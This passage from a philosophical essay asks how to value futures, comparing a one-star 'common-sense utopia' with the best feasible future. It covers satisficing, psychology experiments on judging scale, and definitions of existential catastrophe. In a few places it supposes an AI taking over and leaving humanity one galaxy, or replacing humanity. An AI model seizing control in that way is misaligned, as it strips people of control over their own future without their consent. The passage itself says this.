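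Many moral views separate what is best from what is permissible. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) argues that an act with the best consequences can still be wrong. A surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even if five survivors are better than one. A leader who gave up common-sense utopia for a 1% chance of the best feasible future would be gambling with everyone's life, almost certainly without everyone's consent.

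A ban on fanatical gambles would rule out the 0.001% chance but presumably allow a 60–40 gamble with extinction, while a ban on imposing serious risks without consent would rule out both. The case for the second ban is weaker, though, if extinction comes later. In the 10% gamble that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, humanity dies out in a few hundred years, so nobody alive when the choice is made has to die early. Most of the people who lose out would have been born later, and many of them will never exist as a result. Someone who still refuses that gamble needs a reason beyond protecting people from being killed.

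They might instead be averse to risk. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* gives the example of someone who prefers 30 units of a good for certain to a 50% chance of 100 units, even though the gamble yields 50 units on average and each unit is worth the same to them. Most people would consider this preference permissible. It conflicts with the independence axiom behind the fractional scale, so for this person we can't measure a future's value by asking what gamble would be equally good.

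Ordinary risk aversion probably won't make common-sense utopia preferable to a gamble on the best future on a linear view, though. Suppose someone treats a chance *p* of success as if it were only *p*². They would then value the 50% chance of 100 units at 25, and choose the sure 30. If common-sense utopia contains 0.0001 of the value in the best feasible future, a 1% chance of the best is equally good, because it counts as 0.01², or 0.0001. But a 10% chance counts as 0.01, a hundred times the value of the utopia. And if common-sense utopia contains only 10⁻²² of the value, even a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of the best is as good as the utopia.

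### Settling for good enough

On satisficing views, we don't have to bring about the best outcome we can, only one that is good enough. Michael Slote defended this idea as a less demanding form of consequentialism, and argued that it can be rational to choose less even when getting more would require no further sacrifice. The idea fits some everyday judgments. *Satisficing*, a short entry, points out that giving away half your money seems better than giving away 5%, yet on the common-sense view, you aren't required to give half.

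Hurka (1990), in *Two kinds of satisficing*, noticed that "good enough" is ambiguous. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, sets out the two meanings:

- Absolute-level satisficing requires an outcome above some fixed threshold of goodness.
- Comparative satisficing requires an outcome reasonably close to the best one available.

Absolute-level and comparative satisficing differ most when things are already going well. If the world is above the threshold, absolute-level satisficing doesn't require any further improvement. According to *Satisficing and substantive values*, comparative satisficing still requires a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement the agent could make. Hurka found the absolute version plausible and attractive, at least when combined with some views about the good, but found the comparative version neither plausible nor attractive.

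This closely matches the disagreement over how to measure success. Common-sense utopia is good enough for someone who only requires that everyone flourish, but not for a comparative satisficer, who requires at least half the value of the best option. Comparative satisficing might allow someone to stop at half the galaxies, but not at one star. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 1 unit and the best feasible future is worth 10,000. The 1% gamble is then worth 100 in expectation, so comparative satisficing requires an option worth at least 50, and we would have to take the gamble.

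Absolute-level satisficing lets us keep common-sense utopia. But on the usual formulation, it also lets us do whatever has the highest expected value, so it allows the gamble too. People who think it would be monstrous to risk everyone's life for a 1% chance of the best future want a view that forbids the gamble.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of the view he considers lets people bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose humanity is already certain to reach the best feasible future, and someone can press a button that leaves us with common-sense utopia instead. Nobody gains from this. Absolute-level satisficing permits pressing the button, since common-sense utopia is above the threshold. Comparative satisficing with a 90% requirement forbids it, but would allow someone to destroy a tenth of the best feasible future,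 which on a linear view could mean two billion galaxies.

Some defenders of satisficing answer that we may do less than the best only when doing more would demand too great a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that these sacrifice-based versions also fail, though later defenders claim to have found one that doesn't permit pointless losses. Either way, the button example shows that choosing common-sense utopia over a dangerous gamble is very different from giving up something better for nothing.

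Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* uses two characters to draw this distinction. Suzy turns down a better option because something good enough gives her all she wants. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but turns down the better option because she would have to give up something else she cares about. Tucker says that people who claim to defend satisficing usually defend only choices like Mary's. Someone who refuses the gamble because it would probably kill everyone is like Mary. To be like Suzy, they would have to be content with common-sense utopia even if they could have the best feasible future without risk or sacrifice.

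### What would settle the disagreement

The replies to the gamble give different answers about what is better and what we may do. Here common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 except on the bounded view:

| Reply | Is the 1% gamble better? | May we keep the utopia? | May we take the gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on value | No | Yes | No, if we must do what is best |
| Ban on imposing the risk | Yes | Yes | No |
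| Absolute-level satisficing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparative satisficing, at least half the best | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who uses an absolute measure doesn't need any of these replies. They can call common-sense utopia very good because of the lives in it, accept that the gamble is better still, and even take it. They need a bounded view, or something like it, only if they also want to say that the sure utopia is better. Someone who scores futures as fractions can adopt a ban or absolute-level satisficing just as easily. If the ceiling is low enough, there is little to dispute, because common-sense utopia does well on the fractional measure too.

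Someone might resist the gamble only because they object to imposing risks on others. To test this, suppose that nobody chooses, and an unstoppable natural process will give humanity either common-sense utopia for certain or a 1% chance of the best feasible future. We are waiting to learn which. A person who objects only to imposing risks could hope for the gamble. If they would still hope for the sure utopia, a rule about what people may do can't explain their preference.

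Forethought also compares two choices about an individual life, one with risk and one without. In the first, you can have ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years with no net wellbeing. In the second, you can have the same ten good years, or three days of the best possible experience followed by no net wellbeing for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 0.1% of ten years, so the gamble and the three days offer about the same amount of wellbeing on average. Forethought finds that the ten good years seem better in both choices, or that it's at least unclear which option is better. Risk aversion can't explain that reaction to the second choice, because it involves no gamble.

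For civilisations, we could compare a billion years of common-sense utopia with ten million years of the best feasible future followed by a painless end. Neither option involves a gamble, and the second lasts 1% as long. If each year of the best feasible future is worth 10,000 years of the utopia, the second option is a hundred times better. Someone who would still prefer the first either doubts that the difference in value is so large or cares about how long humanity lasts.

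They might reasonably doubt it, because nobody knows how good the best lives could be. Forethought's examples are some evidence that the best possible experiences aren't a thousand times better than the best we have now. But Forethought warns that we may lack the imagination to judge, and that human minds didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. If much better experiences are possible, someone could correctly judge how much ten times as many lives would be worth and still be wrong about the gamble.

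## Experiments on judging amounts and proportions

Each side can say that the other's intuition comes from how the future was described. People who would keep common-sense utopia rather than take a 10% chance of the best feasible future may not grasp how much larger that future is. Those who find common-sense utopia dismal because it has a tiny fraction of the possible value may have let the fraction distract them from a hundred billion happy lives. Psychologists have tested for both kinds of mistake, but with ice cream, crockery and rescue programmes rather than whole futures.

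### Ice cream in the wrong cup

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it partly empty. Another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. Students saw either one serving or both, and stated the most they would pay for each serving they saw.

| | 8 oz, underfilled cup | 7 oz, overfilled cup |
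|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Seen side by side | $1.85 | $1.56 |

Another 104 students priced dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had 31 intact pieces. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 on average for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Those who saw both offered slightly more for the larger.

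Hsee explains this by what people find easy to judge. Few of us know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. With two servings side by side, we can compare the amounts directly. He expects people in the ice cream business to make the mistake less often, because they know whether 8 ounces is a lot.

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"* (2023) describes a replication of these two studies and a third, in which students thought a friend more generous for giving a $45 scarf, among the most expensive scarves in the shop, than a $55 coat, among the cheapest coats. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the SIPS psychology conference, presented the results. Among 403 participants, the cheaper or smaller option again did better in all three studies when people judged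 it alone. The gap for ice cream was only 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 in the original. There was weaker support for the other half of the finding, that people prefer the larger amount when they see both.

Common-sense utopia looks like the overfilled cup when people imagine it on its own, because nothing seems to be missing. Few people can intuitively grasp how much good there is in a hundred billion happy lives, or in 10²² times as many. Once they learn that humanity could have reached billions of galaxies, the same lives seem to fill only the bottom of an enormous cup. This could produce the "missing mood" that worries Moorhouse. The same effect could therefore make the utopia look nearly perfect to one person and barren to another, and neither impression reliably measures its value.

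We can call the students' prices a mistake because a customer has reason to care only about the amount of ice cream, not the cup. But people who disagree about futures disagree about whether more is better, and by how much. Someone with a bounded view may give little weight to the extra galaxies without having misjudged how many there are.

Side-by-side comparison can also mislead. Hsee imagines a novelist who writes two versions of a book and asks a critic which to publish. The critic reads both, but the public will read only one, so the critic may recommend the version that readers would enjoy less. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that, for a similar reason, people may choose a tedious job at $70,000 over an interesting one at $60,000 that would make them happier.

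In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments. People who compared options side by side overestimated how much happier they would be to sell 160 copies of a book instead of 80, or 240 instead of 160. They didn't overestimate the effect of differences in kind. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall result as mixed.

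The inhabitants of common-sense utopia are like the novelist's readers because they experience only one future. To know what their lives are like, we should probably imagine those lives without thinking about the other galaxies. But someone choosing between futures has to compare them, because we can't tell what a future is missing from how its inhabitants feel.

### A larger share or more lives

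Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* that people judged a programme that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer people were at risk. By this pattern, people would think it better to save 4,500 of 11,000 people at risk than 4,500 of 250,000. The researchers called the effect "psychophysical numbing".

This effect hasn't replicated consistently. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people in the US and UK. They reproduced one result in both attempts, but participants preferred to save the *smaller* proportion in all three attempts at the other. The size of the group at risk affected people's judgements each time, but the direction varied. This makes it harder to argue that a tiny fraction will always make a good outcome feel worthless.

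*Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) used scenarios in which saving a larger proportion of people meant saving fewer lives. In one, someone has released anthrax over two cities, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. Treating the first city saves 225 of the 300 people who would otherwise die there (75%), while treating the second saves 230 of 920 (25%).

In his first experiment, 44 students each saw five pairs of programmes side by side, and 48% of their answers favoured the larger proportion. So some people still favour the larger proportion when they can see all the numbers, even when that means saving fewer lives.

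Bartels then checked in his second experiment whether people would stand by this. Seventy students made six choices and afterwards rated how much the number saved and the proportion saved should matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the number an average of 0.74 and the proportion 0.52. Forty-nine of the 70 gave the number more weight. When students had strongly favoured the larger proportion, they tended to say afterwards that they had given the proportion too much weight or the number too little.

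In his third experiment, students who preferred careful analysis favoured proportions less than students who relied on intuition. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* also links this preference to less deliberation, but only when it leads people to save fewer lives, as when someone would rather save 10 people out of 10 than 11 out of 100.

These results count against treating a higher percentage as better whatever it is a percentage *of*. They don't count against the fractional measure when every option has the same denominator. There are 1,220 people at risk in the two cities together, so the programmes save

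225 / 1,220 ≈ 18.4% and 230 / 1,220 ≈ 18.9%

and the programme that saves more people also saves the larger share. With futures, the students' mistake is possible only when the scores come from different optima, as in the example of the small and large universes.

There is another reason not to carry our reaction to a low rescue rate over to common-sense utopia. Saving 230 of 920 people leaves 690 to die, and the result surely seems poor partly because we think of them. Nobody dies because the other galaxies are empty. We may still think it a loss that no one lives there, but the rescue experiments give no evidence about how bad that loss is.

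### Not noticing scale

People show scope insensitivity when the amount they will pay for something good barely depends on how much of it they would get. Students in Hsee's experiment even offered less money for more ice cream, but only when they had nothing to compare it with. A weak response to scale may therefore mean that people had too little to judge the amount by, not that they don't care about it.

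People also don't always care less about each further addition. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) argue that an extra unit can sometimes have a larger effect on how much people value something when there is already a lot of it. So an intuition that the millionth galaxy matters less than the first isn't just an automatic response to large amounts.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tried to make people more sensitive to scale. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for reducing the risk to be society's highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about an event that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The median answer for extinction was 20% without the city question and 9.5% with it.

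Although both groups considered the same catastrophe, the group given a smaller one for comparison gave answers half as large. The comparison made almost no difference to how participants would divide resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers favour work on extinction, the averages were 0.54 and 0.64, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

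In another experiment, with 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a short lesson in multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Most of them solved the practice problems, but the lesson didn't detectably change either the probability they required or their priorities.

Coleman and colleagues point out that participants may care more about people who are suffering now, or may doubt that society can do much about extinction. Someone can have either attitude and fully understand the numbers, so the result doesn't necessarily show that people can't take large stakes seriously even with help, as a defender of the linear view might argue.

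Even an intuition that comes from a poor grasp of numbers could be correct. Suppose someone judges futures with a million and a billion flourishing galaxies about equally good because they can't picture the difference between the two numbers. If value has a low ceiling, they are right by luck. Explaining where the intuition came from makes it weaker evidence, but we still need an argument about value to show that it is false.

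A related problem affects the gambles that define the fractional scale. *Relativistic financial decisions*, a paper on retirement saving, describes experiments in which the options people were shown almost completely determined which gamble they chose, and also affected how much guaranteed money they thought a gamble was worth. Scoring common-sense utopia means finding the gamble that matches it. A person choosing from a list of chances from 0.1% to 5% might pick a much lower number than someone whose list runs from 10% to 90%.

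That wouldn't change the utopia's true score, but it's a reason to be cautious about anyone's first answer, including the strong intuition that a 10% chance of the best feasible future is too low.

### How bad it is to lose a good future

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about the future of humanity more directly. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three outcomes:

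- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe kills 80% of people.
- A catastrophe kills everyone.

Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

One group of participants saw only the three outcomes. A second group also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. A third group read that survivors would recover and humanity would have a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

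| Sample | Outcomes only | With reminder | With very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People whose top cause was existential risk | 86% | not tested | 95% |

Participants could have worked out most of what was in the reminder for themselves, so its effect suggests that many of them hadn't been thinking about the long term. The description of a very good future gave them new information. It's reasonable to think extinction worse when it would prevent a better future, so their response to the description isn't a framing effect like the one with the cups.

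The results support the idea that forgone good counts, but they don't show which good people had in mind. Only the version with the very good future told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some may have been reacting to that loss more than to the happy lives extinction would prevent. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4. In Coleman and colleagues' research, the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

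People who prefer an absolute measure can point out that participants put an enormous value on a future much like common-sense utopia without knowing what fraction of the best it was. Defenders of the fractional measure can reply that if losing that future is so bad, getting it instead of something far better could also be very bad. These results don't settle the matter, because Schubert and colleagues compared a very good future with extinction, not with a better one, and none of the other experiments compared whole futures with the best feasible one.

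An experiment could adapt Parfit's method by asking people to compare three outcomes: extinction, a common-sense utopia around one star, and a future with equally happy people around the stars of billions of galaxies. Participants would say which step was greater, from extinction to the utopia or from the utopia to the larger future. In another version, the third outcome would have as many people as the utopia but much better lives, to separate views about quantity from views about quality. Researchers could also tell some participants what fraction of the best future's value the utopia had on a linear view, to see whether the number changed their answers. If most people thought the first step was greater in every version, the linear view would be unpopular, though it could still be true.

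## Which futures count as existential catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, extinction or something comparably bad for humanity's whole future. Most definitions include futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. On a linear view, a permanent common-sense utopia around one star loses almost as much value as extinction does, though it is nothing like extinction for the people living in it. Several standard definitions count both as existential catastrophes.

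### Extinction alone

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, value its clarity but think it leaves out too much. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. By the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though the regime had already done most of the damage.

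Whether human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on when it happens and what replaces us. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction should count. She adds that even premature extinction needn't be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced our species. Even an AI with no feelings could replace us without catastrophe if it created many other beings with very good lives.

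Forethought describes the opposite case, in which an AI takes over and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as we conserve giant pandas, but creates a future of almost no value. Forethought counts this as an existential catastrophe.

Still, people can use a definition based on extinction without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Greaves notes that every other existing definition uses evaluative terms, and the wider ones below all depend on a view about value.

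### Losing potential

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, introduced a wider definition in 2002. He called a risk existential if a bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the possible disasters into four groups, using "posthuman" for a civilisation that has developed far beyond present human capacities:

- Bangs: a fairly sudden disaster causes extinction.
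- Crunches: human life continues but can never become posthuman.
- Shrieks: a posthuman world comes about, but it contains very little of the good that it could have.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value, or achieves only a minuscule part of what it could have.

A permanent common-sense utopia could easily belong on this list. If its inhabitants can never become posthuman, it is a crunch, like the static world government that Bostrom compares to *Brave New World*. If they are already posthuman, it looks more like a shriek on a linear view.

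But Bostrom admits that we can't identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He considers the idea that a posthuman world would be desirable largely because people alive now could live to see it. If so, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of us would die first, barring breakthroughs in life extension or widespread use of cryonics. He doesn't try to settle whether this is right.

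Common-sense utopia does much better by another standard in the same paper. Bostrom calls a disaster "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently and radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. People in common-sense utopia can already live such lives, so nothing terminal has happened to *them*. Their future is an existential catastrophe only if we treat Earth-originating life as the victim, or count the people who will never exist.

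Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord quote, refers to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. That year he also introduced the category of flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but can only ever achieve a small part of the value it could otherwise have had. On a linear view of value, a technologically mature common-sense utopia that can never expand is a flawed realisation.

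Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. He divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, the last of which he describes as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Common-sense utopia doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. It involves no extinction or collapse, and it isn't terrible, although on a linear view it has very little value compared with what was possible.

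Ord accepts that a catastrophe needn't involve suffering. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his view that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, simply locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer immediately but may lose a great deal in the long run.

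Ord's comparison with an uneducated child works well for a world stuck with today's medicine, since its people would keep dying of diseases they could have learned to cure. It works less well for common-sense utopia, because the uneducated child has a worse life, while most of what the utopia lacks would have gone to people who never exist. The comparison therefore gives us little reason to call the utopia a catastrophe unless we already think those missing lives matter.

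The threshold is also vague. Ord says only that an existential catastrophe destroys most of our potential and that "very little remains", so losing half wouldn't be enough. Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by referring to the destruction of the "vast majority" of humanity's potential. It calls smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", but adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant.

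### What potential is

Greaves examines three things "potential" could mean. The first is the value of the best future that remains possible. She thinks this definition fails because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. A totalitarian regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown would also leave the best possible future as good as before, though most people would want to count such a regime as an existential catastrophe.

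Another possibility is the value we would expect if humanity followed the best course of action open to it. But a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because we don't expect humanity to follow that course. If everyone acted ideally, the rulers would presumably give up power, so the loss would seem much smaller by this measure than it really is.

Greaves concludes that the most useful meaning of potential is expected value. This meaning avoids both problems, because an event can greatly reduce the chance of a good future without making one impossible.

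Her distinctions matter for common-sense utopia because a society might stay around one star even though it could leave. Suppose its people keep functional starships in a museum and never want to use them. The best future still open to them is as good as ever, so they have lost no potential in the first sense. They have also lost none in the second sense if the best course would be to launch the ships. But if we are practically certain they will never leave, the expected value of their future is close to that of common-sense utopia alone.

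Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. The museum society is a good example of the second. A treaty that made settlement permanently impossible would differ because it would remove the option.

### A large share of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They reached this definition by considering a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. If people did escape and recover, it would be odd to say that their potential had been permanently destroyed. But it would also be odd to exclude the regime, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid an existential catastrophe.

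For an example with numbers, suppose humanity's future is now worth 8% of the best feasible future in expectation. A worthless regime takes over, with a 1% chance of escape, after which humanity's prospects would return to 8%. The expected value falls to

0.01 × 8% = 0.08%

so 99% of it is gone. If the chance of escape later disappears, humanity loses all the remaining 0.08%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a sequence two existential catastrophes. That seems right if we want to explain why the last chance of escape is worth protecting, but the first catastrophe cost 99 times as much value as the second.

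Greaves makes the definition more precise. Writing E for the expected value of the future now, E(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) for its value if humanity goes immediately but painlessly extinct, C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > *α* × (E − E(X))

Here *α* is the share that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If extinction has a value of 0, the right-hand side is *α* times the current expected value.

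This is a fractional measure, but the fraction isn't a share of the best feasible future. It is a share of what humanity could already expect, so settling for far less than the best isn't always a catastrophe. With current prospects at 8%, different permanent outcomes give these results:

| Value locked in, as a share of the best | Expected value lost | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 90%? |
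|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none (a gain) | No | No |
| 5% | 37.5% | No | No |
| 3% | 62.5% | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |

A future that achieves 5% of the feasible value isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold, because humanity wasn't expected to do much better. On a linear view, 5% is also enormous in absolute terms, equivalent to ideal societies in a billion galaxies. But a common-sense utopia around one star would achieve only about 10⁻²² of the feasible value, so making it permanent would lose practically all the expected value.

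The results can be strange when prospects are very good or very bad. If humanity's prospects were 90%, an event that locked in 40% would lose more than half of the expected value and so be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, even though 40% is five times as good as the 8% in the example above. If prospects were already down to 0.015%, locking in 0.01% would lose only a third and would not count. Two people could therefore agree about how good a future would be but disagree about whether reaching it was a catastrophe, because one had been more optimistic beforehand.

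A series of losses can also add up to a large one without any single loss reaching the threshold. If expected value falls from 8% to 5%, then to 3%, 2% and 1.2%, no single step removes half of what was left, but together they remove 85% of the original value. Forethought proposes a wider category of "grand challenges", which are events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Each drop in this example would easily count if our decisions could affect it.

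The formula doesn't work for people who don't think extinction would be bad. If they expect the future to be 1 unit worse than extinction, then E − E(X) is −1. With a threshold of 50%, an event is an existential catastrophe if it loses more than −0.5 units, so an event that changes nothing would qualify. Greaves recognizes that her definitions work only if extinction would be enormously bad, and she says people who disagree would need a different benchmark.

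The expected-value definition is useful for decisions because it shows which events would change our prospects most. It isn't a good way to judge how well a completed future went, since the result depends on what people could have expected beforehand.

### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define an existential eucatastrophe, the opposite of an existential catastrophe, as an event after which the expected value of the future is much greater than before. They call the chance of such an event existential hope. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and escape from a seemingly permanent regime would be another.

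If the expected value of humanity's future is 8% of the value of the best feasible future, and an event guarantees that half of all resources will go to their best possible use, the expected value rises to at least 50%. This event is a eucatastrophe by the expected-value definition, although up to half of the best feasible value is still missing. Someone who compares every outcome with the best might regard the same event as an enormous failure.

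Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that Bostrom's definition makes failing to achieve a eucatastrophe a catastrophe, because he compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach. They find it more natural to talk about events than non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, we would normally say that something wonderful didn't happen, not that a catastrophe lasted for billions of years. We could say the same of a common-sense utopia that never settles the galaxies.

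Greaves shows that existential risk and existential hope often go together. Suppose humanity has an even chance of settling the universe and creating 16% of the best feasible value, and will otherwise stay in common-sense utopia around one star. On a linear view, its prospects are worth 8% of the best feasible value. Success would double them and failure would destroy almost all of them, so anything that makes success more likely both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk. If success were already 99% likely, prospects would be worth 15.84%. Failure would still be an existential catastrophe, but success would add only 0.16 percentage points, which is too little to be a eucatastrophe.

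She says the reverse holds when failure is almost certain, since failing then changes little. On a linear view, however, failure would have to be extremely close to certain. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of success would be worth 0.0016% of the best feasible future, which is vastly more than common-sense utopia, so humanity would lose nearly all its expected value by failing. Draper thinks someone who loses a lottery at long odds should be only mildly disappointed. If he is right, an event can meet the definition of an existential catastrophe without being much of a misfortune.

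### When the catastrophe happens

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. Greaves also considers defining it by the value humanity actually loses. Under that definition, we couldn't be sure which events were catastrophes until much later. If someone helps a stranger across the road, and this changes who is born and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, but not obviously a problem, since nobody could have predicted it.

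Using expected value avoids this result but raises the question of how to calculate the change. Greaves describes a dictatorship that is secretly permanent, while everyone outside its inner circle still hopes to overthrow it. If their evidence suggests a 90% chance of overthrowing it and returning to prospects of 8%, and a 10% chance that it is permanent and worthless, their future has an expected value of 7.2%. When they discover the truth, simply updating on the discovery reduces the expected value to zero, which makes the discovery itself look like a catastrophe.

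Greaves thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it. She therefore prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which changes only the probabilities of things the event would cause. The discovery doesn't make the dictatorship permanent, so under this method it doesn't change expected value.

An existential catastrophe could also go unnoticed in a world that everyone enjoys. If an early treaty made it impossible ever to leave the solar system, and people understood this only a thousand years later, then on a linear view the catastrophe happened when they signed the treaty, even if nothing about their lives changed that day.

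Greaves also adds a permanence condition to her preferred definition. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all. After 2200, the sadist is dead, the victims have no descendants and life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that from extinction. But because the rest of the future is unharmed, Greaves thinks we might want to exclude such cases and focus on lasting losses, which are the ones that concern people in practice.

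### The same futures under each definition

The table below applies the definitions on a linear view, with current prospects worth 8% of the best feasible future. In its last column, a future has near-zero value if its value is within 0.001 of zero, the range MacAskill and Trammell use.

| Future | Extinction | Potential almost all lost | At least half of expected value lost | Value near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
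| Earth-originating life dies out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent totalitarianism on Earth | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common-sense utopia, permanently around one star | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half of all resources used ideally, the rest wasted | No | No | No | No |
| AI takes over and leaves people one galaxy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misery throughout the reachable universe | No | Yes | Yes | No |

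The table has no column for Greaves's definition in terms of lost value because applying it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Making common-sense utopia permanent loses no value if humanity would have died out instead, but if humanity would have reached the best feasible future, it loses almost all of that future's value.

On the linear view, a permanent common-sense utopia is an existential catastrophe under the three wider definitions, taken literally. On the bounded views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative table, the utopia scores 0.8, so it wouldn't be near zero or have lost most of its potential. Someone with a bounded view can use the same definitions and still call the utopia a great success.

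The AI takeover is harder to classify. Suppose the AI leaves humanity one galaxy out of 20 billion and does nothing good or bad with the others. By Forethought's count of star systems, a typical galaxy has about 500 billion stars, so humanity could have hundreds of billions of societies as good as common-sense utopia. Everyone could be richer than anybody alive today. But even if people used the galaxy ideally, the future would score only 5 × 10⁻¹¹. They would need 20 million galaxies to leave the near-zero range, and 800 million to keep half of their original prospects.

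If the AI filled its own galaxies with flourishing beings, the future could score very highly. An impartial observer might then say that no existential catastrophe had occurred, even though humans had lost control of nearly everything. That wouldn't make the takeover acceptable, and people could still object that the AI had taken their future without consent. But this injustice would lower the score only if the moral view behind the score treated injustice as bad in itself.

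A universe full of misery, in the last row of the table, scores around −1, which is far from zero. By MacAskill and Trammell's definition, humanity has "survived" in that universe, and the misery lowers Flourishing instead. This works in their model because Flourishing is an average that can include negative values. But anyone who uses Surviving as the probability of avoiding disaster will leave out the worst disasters.

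### Suffering by the amount

Some researchers use a separate term, s-risk, for a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. This standard is absolute because it depends on the amount of suffering, not on how much good humanity could have achieved.

A future can meet this standard and still do extremely well by fractional ones. Imagine that 99% of the galaxies humanity could reach flourish ideally, while 1% contain equally intense misery. With good and bad weighted equally on a linear view, the future scores

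0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

That makes it a near-best future, although it contains 200 million galaxies of misery. The torture in Greaves's example of the sadist would also cause suffering on an astronomical scale, but under her condition of permanence it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

Extinction and permanent common-sense utopia can be existential catastrophes without involving much suffering. The term s-risk is useful even to people who accept a wide definition of existential catastrophe, because it picks out futures that contain a great deal of suffering but may still score highly overall. The term doesn't help us compare common-sense utopia with better futures, since neither need contain much suffering.

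### More than two grades

The term "existential catastrophe" divides futures into two groups, but in 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed a scale with seven levels. A *strong utopia* achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A *weak utopia* achieves less, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations. A *pretty good* outcome is at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people today.

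Soares calls the next two levels down "meh". One has a lot of conscious experience and the other has little or none. Neither is worse than an empty universe, but a *weak dystopia* is, and a *strong dystopia* is about as bad as physically possible.

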